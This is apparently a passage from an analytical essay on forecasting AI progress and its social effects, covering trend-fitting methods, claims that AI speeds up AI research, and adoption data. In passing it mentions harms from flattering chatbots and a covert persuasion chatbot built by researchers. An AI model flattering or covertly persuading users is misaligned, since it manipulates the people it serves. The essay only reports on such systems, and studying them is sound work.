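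A published confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of starting year. The 95% interval for the post-2023 doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives projections from 24 to 52 hours, which excludes the results for both of the other starting years. More statistics will not settle which year is right. A long period has more data but includes models such as GPT-2, which developers built and trained very differently. A short period reflects current methods but contains few models, so one unusual model can tilt the trend line.

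When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated how much the growth of its capability index had sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the announcement, shows how much the estimate depended on where the company placed the bend, the point where the trend line gets steeper. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the bend one model later, to Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but the faster rate covers only two months.

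As a thought experiment, the same analysis extrapolated from the fast reading. If the time horizon doubled every month from then on, models would handle five-year tasks by the end of 2026. The author did not think this likely. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

The projection also depends on its starting value. The worked example starts from a single model, so the error in that model's value carries through the whole projection. If the forecaster waited three months and started from Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, the 4.3-month doubling time would give more than 50 hours for November 2026 instead of 34. A line fitted to many models is less sensitive to the latest model's value because it does not have to pass through it.

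### Scores that cannot pass 100%

An exponential makes no sense for an exam score, which would eventually exceed 100%. The usual choice is an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

A logistic curve gives the score at time t as L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, m is the date at which the score reaches half of it, and k sets how steep the curve is. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is nearly the exponential L × e^(−km) × e^(kt). A forecaster can estimate k and the product L × e^(−km) from early data, but not L and m separately, because a low ceiling with an early midpoint fits those data about as well as a high ceiling with a late one.

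The two curves below have the same steepness (k = 1). One has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at year 5, and the other has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint about eight months earlier.

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 95.3% | 48.8% |

After three years the curves are about one percentage point apart, a gap that errors in a real benchmark could easily hide. Five years after that, one curve is close to a perfect score while the other has levelled off at 50%.

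The forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from something other than the trend. The test itself sets an upper limit, which is about 93% on MMLU because some of its questions are faulty, but models built with current methods might level off below that limit. The same problem affects quantities without an obvious ceiling. An apparently exponential rise in the time horizon could be the early part of an S-curve, since the data so far would look the same either way.

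Scores flatten near the top of the curve, so a chart of a saturated benchmark seems to show progress slowing down even when it is speeding up. Suppose a model's capability rises by 0.55 units in a year, the average rate that Ho and colleagues found on their common scale, and a benchmark has a steepness of 1 on that scale. A model that scored 50% would rise to 63%, or to 75% if progress were twice as fast, and the difference would be obvious. A model that began at 95% would reach 97% at the normal pace and 98% at the double pace. A few errors in the answer key could hide that one-point difference.

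### Testing a curve on later models

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit any set of past test scores, so a close fit doesn't show that it will predict future scores. A better test is to fit the curve only to the older scores and check how well it predicts the recent ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extended trends in four measures of capability using eight curves. These ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, y = a + b / (t₀ − t), which goes to infinity on the date t₀. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to a cut-off date, measured its errors over the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. They also ran the test with daily values in place of releases, because companies that release models more often can appear to be improving faster.

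On three of the measures (Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a composite of mathematics tests), the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

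The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for that situation. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to other areas.

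A six-month test is a reasonable guide to the next six months but a poor one to the next five years, because a hyperbola and a pair of lines can agree closely over half a year and then diverge completely. The pair of lines did better in the test, but it is hard to forecast with. Nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed, and the next change of method could make the trend steeper or flatter.

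### Predicting scores from computing power

Other methods extend the trend by training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, instead of by date. Researchers count it in individual arithmetic operations, and a large model takes 10²⁴ or more. This approach appeals to companies because they can choose how much compute to buy.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), an early study from Epoch AI, made the prediction in two steps. It began with a scaling law, a formula for a model's pretraining loss. Scaling laws typically look like this:

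loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training smaller models. Researchers then fitted an S-curve that converts the loss into a benchmark score.

The study used 36 models of different sizes from 11 families. It predicted the larger models' overall scores from those of the smaller models alone, with an average error of 6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in compute. Predictions for individual tasks were less accurate. More than half of the tasks had errors under 10%, but a few, especially multiple-choice tasks, had very large errors. Predictions were also poor when all the available models had low scores, as one would expect if scores follow an S-curve.

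This method has aged because so much improvement now comes after pretraining: no curve from loss to score could fit both GPT-4o and o3.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, deal with this by asking how well a model could do with a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. Many developers start from the same pretrained model and end up with widely varying scores, so the researchers estimate the upper edge of the results. They avoid the single highest score, which might be a fluke, and use the 98th percentile, the level that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed:

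q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz), where z = log₁₀(compute)

The floor is y₀, the ceiling is y₀ + L, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index. The researchers use a lopsided penalty to fit the curve to the upper edge of the data, whereas ordinary curve fitting would run it through the middle. Each point by which a model's score exceeds the curve adds 0.98 to the penalty, and each point by which it falls short adds only 0.02. The total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the models are above the curve.

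The data covered about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimated upper edge of scores was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on the GPQA science questions. Models straight out of pretraining were already near the edge on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions, so post-training had much more to add there.

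Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, and to a lesser extent in following instructions, more new models scored above the old curve than intended, because developers had learned to get more from the same compute. Averaged over all the tests, the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points, so including compute helps, but less than one might expect.

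These tests measured whether the curve holds from one period to the next. The researchers deliberately scored new models only within the range of compute that the old ones had covered, so the results are weak evidence about a model ten times larger than any before it. The leaderboard also contains only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and so leaves out the most capable models. The curve gives a score for an amount of compute, so forecasting the score on a given date also requires predicting how much compute developers will be using by then.

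### Chips, spending and better methods

Training compute and time horizons have both grown by a factor of three to four a year, according to research that *METR Time Horizons* cites. If compute were the main cause of progress, the trend would last as long as companies could keep buying enough chips to sustain that growth. The post predicts that this will become very difficult after 2030, when another round of growth would cost trillions of dollars.

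The post also predicted an earlier slowdown, in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could multiply it many times over without buying many more chips. Once it takes up a large share of their compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. This argument is reasonable, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. By the post's arithmetic, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make time horizons ten times longer, and the gap would remain even if growth then returned to the old rate.

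Spending depends partly on revenue, and revenue growth has been rising. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the rise in the combined growth rate comes from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

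When two companies are each growing at a constant rate, their combined revenue can still grow faster every year. If one has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A chart of the best model at each date can bend upwards for a similar reason, when a company that improves faster overtakes a slower one.

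Developers also find ways to get more from each chip. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two sources of progress into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate when it supplies half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast when it supplies two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

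### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

People find most of these efficiency improvements, with increasing help from AI models. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, extending a straight line through past data will give forecasts that are too low.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence that this has begun. METR spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated a 1.9-fold speedup in Anthropic's index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less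 closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out the simplest alternative, that progress jumped once when Mythos arrived and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure is the most important number in the assessment for anyone extending the trend, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, along with other evidence. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

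AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and AI does not supply those. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in efficiency. A two- to threefold gain in efficiency then requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because the easier discoveries have already been made. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about 12.

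Anthropic's estimate of how much productivity gains increase overall progress was much lower. In April 2026 its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, but the company calculated that overall progress had less than doubled. It thought that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would increase progress by a factor of about 1.75. These disagreements are mostly about how much a shortage of chips holds researchers back, and surveying researchers cannot resolve them.

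The surveys are also weak evidence about productivity itself. The April survey was an optional poll on the company's chat system, with 130 responses. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited research showing that people judge such speedups poorly.

Measures of output depend less on people's memory. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding assistants alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is a large assumption about code written by a model, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

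By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work, though AI was automating some components of the research with humans still involved. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors.

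The two statements can both be true. AI can do a large share of the work in building a model without shortening the whole process, if people spend the time they save waiting for experiments to finish. The October report deserves more weight on overall pace, because it gave a finding on that question and Kavukcuoglu gave only a general description. Another possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than Google DeepMind. An outside assessment of Google like the one METR made of Anthropic would help settle this.

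Direct tests suggest that the models are still some way from doing the research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The percentage could be quite different for another technique, since the experiment used only one. Models could still greatly speed up the work of researchers who choose the ideas themselves and leave the programming to a model.

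Cotra thinks the feedback could become very fast, and that naively extrapolating it leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. But according to the same analysis, the feedback could also weaken, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner while the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double its former pace, and faster still for the trend to curve upwards. Anthropic's record since October 2025 covers only about a year, too short to tell a steeper straight line from the beginning of a curve.

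## From a better model to a social effect

Suppose a city offers a chatbot that answers questions about flu vaccination, and the council wants to forecast how many more residents will get vaccinated as a result. Trends in model capability can help the council estimate how well the chatbot will answer. The council needs other evidence to estimate how many residents will hear of the service, try it, and go to the clinic a month later.

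For an effect that works through contact with people, these quantities multiply:

change in the population = (reach × uptake × effect per contact × share of the effect that lasts) − response

Reach is the share of the population offered contact with the system. Uptake is the share of those people who engage with it. The effect per contact is the average change in the people who engage, such as a shift in attitude. The response is what opponents and institutions do to counteract the change.

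In an invented example, the council writes to 40% of adults, and one in ten of them tries the chatbot. Conversations raise the share of users who intend to have the vaccine by 4 percentage points, and half of the people persuaded keep their appointments. Before any response, the gain is 0.4 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.08 percentage points, or 800 people in a city of a million adults. If a better model doubles the effect of each conversation, the gain rises to 1,600 people. But if 40% of adults would have had the vaccine anyway, conversations can raise the share by at most 60 points. Even a chatbot that persuaded every user would then add only 1.2 points, unless more people used it or more of them kept their appointments.

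The terms aren't independent. People who choose to talk to a vaccine chatbot may already lean towards the vaccine, or may be looking for an argument, so an experiment on paid survey participants can give the wrong effect for them. People can also use a chatbot without encountering its argument, as four in ten did with the covert persuader built by Velez and colleagues. Multiplying the terms also leaves out people who hear the argument from a friend. A forecaster who expects many such people could count them as extra reach with a weaker effect per contact.

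Subtracting the response makes sense when opponents run their own campaign. If both parties in an election use equally persuasive chatbots on equally large audiences, better models may not change the result much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a similar problem in their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology. In legal services and scientific research, they argue, competition is so strong that productivity gains lead to an arms race and don't ultimately benefit society. Other responses change a single term, such as reach. If a platform deletes an influence campaign's accounts, the forecaster should lower the campaign's reach and not subtract the same response again at the end.

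### Which terms a better model changes

| Term | If models get better | If models get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Little change for a sender who still has to find an audience | Writing and translating messages costs less, but advertising space does not |
| Uptake | Rises if the product becomes more useful | Rises if good models become free |
| Effect per contact | Probably rises, up to a limit | Longer conversations become affordable |
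| Share that lasts | Unclear | Repeat conversations become affordable |
| Response | Opponents have better models too | Opponents save money too |

The same model could have very different effects depending on who deploys it, because some actors can reach many more people than others. A political campaign has to buy or attract an audience for its chatbot, while a company such as OpenAI already has users and could change how its assistant answers political questions for all of them at once.

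Use of a model can change without any gain in its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 arrived with a switcher that chooses the model automatically. A forecast of reasoning models' effects based on their benchmark scores would have been about a year early for most users.

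### Smooth effects and thresholds

In a smooth response, each gain in capability adds a little to the effect. For example, if a chatbot's answers become slightly clearer, slightly more people follow them. In a threshold response, very little happens until the model becomes good enough or cheap enough for a use to be worthwhile.

A simple calculation shows where that point lies. Let p be the model's chance of doing a task correctly, V the value of a correct result, L the loss from a mistake, and c the cost of running the model and checking its work. Using the model pays if

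pV − (1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p > (c + L) / (V + L)

If a correct result is worth $100, a mistake costs $400, and running and checking cost $10, the model has to succeed more than 82% of the time for the task to be worth handing over. An improvement from 60% to 80% wouldn't change whether a careful user hands over the task, but one from 80% to 85% would. If a mistake costs only $20, the threshold falls to 25%. If a mistake costs $400 but running and checking cost $50, the threshold rises to 90%. A fall in price can therefore make a new use worthwhile even if the model stays the same.

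A forecaster can predict a smooth effect by extending the past relationship between capability and effect. That doesn't work for an effect that appears only when capability reaches a threshold, because past effects are all close to zero until then. The forecaster has to estimate what capability a use requires and when models will reach it. If a use needs a time horizon of 80 hours and the best model has 20, it is two doublings away. That takes 8.6 months at the post-2023 rate and 14 months at METR's original rate. If the use actually needs 160 hours, one more doubling adds 4.3 to 7 months. On an exponential trend, even a poor estimate of the requirement can give a fairly good date, provided that capability is what limits the use.

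Something else often holds back the social effect as well. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to build an early-warning system for such thresholds, call them "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact".

Thresholds also differ between users. If they vary widely, national adoption can rise smoothly even though each user switches abruptly. If many users share a threshold, perhaps because they buy the same software or follow the same regulation, adoption can jump.

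### Having a tool and using it

An actor may have a model that is good enough and cheap enough and still not use it, because of law, reputation or habit. Willingness to use a model is a separate variable that capability trends do little to predict. A court ruling or a change of government can suddenly raise or lower it.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the survey counted software that transcribes dictated notes. In 2023, 11% of the doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and about 12% did in 2024. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage careless use.

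AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor can consult a chatbot about a treatment plan without asking it for a diagnosis. Still, a forecaster's starting estimate would differ greatly depending on which survey they used.

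In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety. AI Futures Project answers that these users are the most cautious, and that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption. For example, a doctor can start using ChatGPT without the meetings, contract and training sessions that a hospital needs when it buys software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

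Which actors matter depends on the outcome being forecast. A single reckless group can release malware, so a forecast of that harm should focus on the least cautious actors. The average cost of hospital treatment depends on what most hospitals do, so a forecast of it should give slow adopters as much weight as fast ones.

### The dispute over speed

The case for fast adoption usually starts with OpenAI's user numbers:

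| Date | Users |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million a week |
| October 2025 | over 800 million a week |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million a week |
| 31 July 2026 | over 1 billion "active" |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week |

The programmer Simon Willison recorded the first two figures, which are for ChatGPT, in his *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) during a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. CTV News reported the next two, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the last for the company's "collective" users. The total grew eightfold in about two years and then 1.5-fold in the following year, but the number of users added each year did not fall. OpenAI gained roughly 350 million users a year in the earlier period and 400 million in the later one. The company reached a billion users later than it had expected.

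Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) compares this record with household technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes, and the telephone took about six. Later inventions generally spread faster, and extending that trend to 2022 suggests a new technology would need about 8 years to reach 10% of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached weekly use by 10% of Americans in just under two years and by 30% about six months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, reaching close to 53% of the population within three years.

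A free website is easier to adopt than a telephone line. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users, so growth must have slowed sharply once curious early users had tried it. That slowdown did not last, as the later figures show.

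Their better argument is that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people can quickly get access to a model, but its effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that slow institutions are evidence about institutions, not about the technology. That may be a good answer to whether AI is "normal", but it doesn't help a forecaster, who has to predict what the institutions will do.

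### Whether use changes institutions

*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts newsletter article on the debate, distinguishes adoption, when people and firms choose to use a product, from diffusion, when they change their processes, structures, laws and norms to suit it.

The American data suggest that use is well ahead of institutional change. In May 2026, 62% of Americans reported using generative AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* A few months earlier, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32% of workers, which is a fairer figure to compare with individual use but still only about half as high. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Workers also used AI in some firms that had not adopted it, and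 using AI for marketing involves much less change than reorganising a company.

Hours of use give an even lower figure. The original *AI as Normal Technology* essay cited an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project replies that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. Its forecasts depend mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and hours of use across the whole workforce are a poor guide to what those groups will do.

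Depth of use has hardly changed by one measure and has risen sharply by another. The share of ChatGPT's users who pay for it was about 5.5% in January 2024 and 4% in April 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. It was roughly 5.6% in 2026, when OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users. But the text passing through OpenAI's interface for developers rose from 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute in October 2025 to more than 15 billion in 2026, while weekly users rose by only about an eighth. Some of that growth may come from models that reason at greater length. The rest probably comes from software that calls the models automatically, and a count of chatbot users misses most of this use.

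The number of conversations people have with the model may be enough to forecast a change in beliefs, but forecasting wages or waiting lists usually requires evidence that organisations are changing how they work. Such changes can take a very long time. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, although the drawbacks are now obvious.

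Much more capable models might remove some of these barriers. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that future systems could learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. This is plausible where firms lack skill or time, because a model that can work out a firm's procedures doesn't need to be taught them, but less plausible where the barrier is permission, such as a medical licence, which a model can't grant itself. Current data won't settle the matter, because we would expect rapid sign-ups and little effect on the whole economy both from slow integration and from the early years of a transformation.

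### Predictable trends and unpredictable consequences

In *A few technical points to keep in mind* (Bowman, 2023), a set of slides about ChatGPT, the researcher Sam Bowman argued that language models follow "shockingly predictable trends", while many important developments are "deeply unpredictable". Developers could reliably turn computing time and public data into commercially valuable improvements, but they could not tell in advance what a particular system could do.

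A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on any single task, because surprises in opposite directions partly cancel. Social effects are harder to predict than the average score, in part because they may depend on one or two abilities and on somebody thinking of a use for them.

Bowman expected many of the biggest effects five years later to look very unlike ChatGPT in 2023, and some to have geopolitical consequences. "Very unlike" is too vague to score. A more testable hypothesis was that power and capital in the technology industry would become more concentrated as the price of the most capable models grew exponentially.

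Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to social effects, which emerge from complicated interactions between people and technology. They say that the spread of AI companions and some of the harms from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by September 2025. They conclude that institutions should prepare to adapt quickly instead of relying on prediction.

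This is a strong argument against trying to list every consequence in advance, but a weaker one against forecasting a particular outcome. The council could predict its vaccination rate quite well without foreseeing that residents would start asking the chatbot about their divorces.

### Making a social forecast

The vaccination example shows how a forecaster can go from a capability trend to a prediction that others can check.

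1. Choose an outcome that somebody already measures, and fix the population and the date. "AI will affect public health" can never be wrong. "The share of adults in the city who have had this winter's flu vaccine by 31 March" can.

2. Find the base rate, meaning what would probably happen without the new system. If the vaccination rate is about 40% and normally moves by a point or two each year, nobody will see a gain of 0.08 points in the total. A trial would need nearly six million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Among people who actually use the chatbot the lasting gain is 2 points, and about 9,400 in each group would be enough. It is often easier to measure the terms separately and multiply them than to measure the total.

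3. Give each term a range. Suppose the 80% ranges are 30–60% for reach, 5–20% for uptake, 2–8 points for the effect of a conversation, and 30–80% for the share that lasts. Multiplying all the low ends gives 0.009 points and multiplying all the high ends gives 0.77, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% range for the product is about 0.03 to 0.26 points. A mistake that affects several terms at once would make it wider.

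4. Add willingness and the response, as conditions where possible. The council's lawyers might refuse to approve the chatbot, so the forecast should give the chance of approval and the effect if they approve it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a bare probability tells officials little about whether their own decisions would change it.

5. Choose early indicators for the most uncertain terms. Weekly conversations would show uptake, and a follow-up survey would show how many intentions last. A benchmark score is at best an indicator of the effect per contact. For forecasts about AI as a whole, Sarma and colleagues suggest signals that should prompt a rethink, such as models completing multiweek software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research.

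6. Set a date for review, and check every term as well as the total. If uptake was half what the council expected and the effect per conversation was double, the total would look right and both errors would go into the next forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

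## Effects on work, software and security

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, could produce the finished work that clients hire freelancers for, such as a floor plan or a playable game. Each agent received the client's brief and files for 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects came from 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

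In October 2025 the best agent passed on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed on about 99 (41.3%), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21%.

People judged this work, so the gain is evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a computer can check. The projects are still more self-contained than most paid work. They came with complete instructions, whereas finding out what the client wants can be a large part of a job. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that required teamwork or continuing contact with the client.

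Freelancers will not necessarily lose 41.3% of their income either. A buyer can't tell in advance which projects the agent will get right, so the value of trying it depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a successful attempt saves a $200 fee, and each attempt costs $30 to run and inspect. If the buyer can still hire a freelancer after a failure, trying the agent pays once it succeeds more than 15% of the time. If a failure also means a missed deadline that costs $200, the agent has to succeed more than 57.5% of the time. The past year's improvement would have made the agent worth trying in the first case but not in the second.

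Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether the models could automate the organisation. In October, they concluded that the models could not yet do this.

### Benchmark hours and office hours

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well models do the work that their own researchers assign. Naam compares these figures with projected time horizons. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so the comparison uses horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also uses the horizons in *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress. All the figures are for 80% success:

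| Projected horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model, estimated from the index | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| The leading model on 1 September, estimated from the index (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

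The top row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same company's model on both sides. Comparing OpenAI's internal work with the leading model's estimated horizon instead makes the ratio about four times as large, even though OpenAI's agents performed no differently.

OpenAI's figures come from its own staff's requests. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) grouped tasks by how long a person would probably take and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A second report, which OpenAI published in November, estimated how often agents finished without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two groups of tasks:

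| 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated from OpenAI's rates by fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two groups, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

The result for October is close to the 12 minutes behind Naam's ratio, so the low figure is probably not an artefact of one method. But the 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is only a little slower than METR's post-2023 trend. The agents improved a great deal at long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and kept the 80% point low. Naam's claim about the level therefore looks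 sound, but the claim about slow growth depends heavily on choosing 80%.

One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Converting its scores into hours means extending a fitted relationship past the longest horizons that METR can measure reliably, so the figure of 26.7 hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even if it were three times too high, the ratios in the bottom row would still be 44 and 59.

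Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this with and criticises the company for not publishing as much as OpenAI. Such a lead could explain part of the bottom row but not the top one, which compares each company with its own model. Anthropic also had no clear lead on the index in October, when Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place.

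The most interesting objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault without giving it permission to do so, or to make an unworkable idea work. If more than 20% of requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. If 15% were, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Removing that 15% from OpenAI's October figures roughly doubles the implied 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to 33 minutes, and raises the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of two quite easily, but a factor of 33 would also need another explanation.

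METR's and OpenAI's time horizons may differ largely because they measure different things. METR timed newcomers on clearly defined tasks. OpenAI used estimated times for real requests, and it cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. If they assigned harder work as the agents improved, the success rates understate the progress. Success also varied by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models.

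A 33-fold difference is consistent with METR's chart, because METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. But it does show that the chart's benchmark hours can't be converted directly into hours of somebody's job, which is a common way to use them.

An agent that needs help can still save a lot of work. If a researcher spends ten minutes rescuing a six-hour task, the task counts as a failure in OpenAI's November measure, but the researcher may have saved most of a day. The company's staff behave as if this happens often. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August, at list prices, and $2,400 in October, though some of the increase came from more expensive models. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents.

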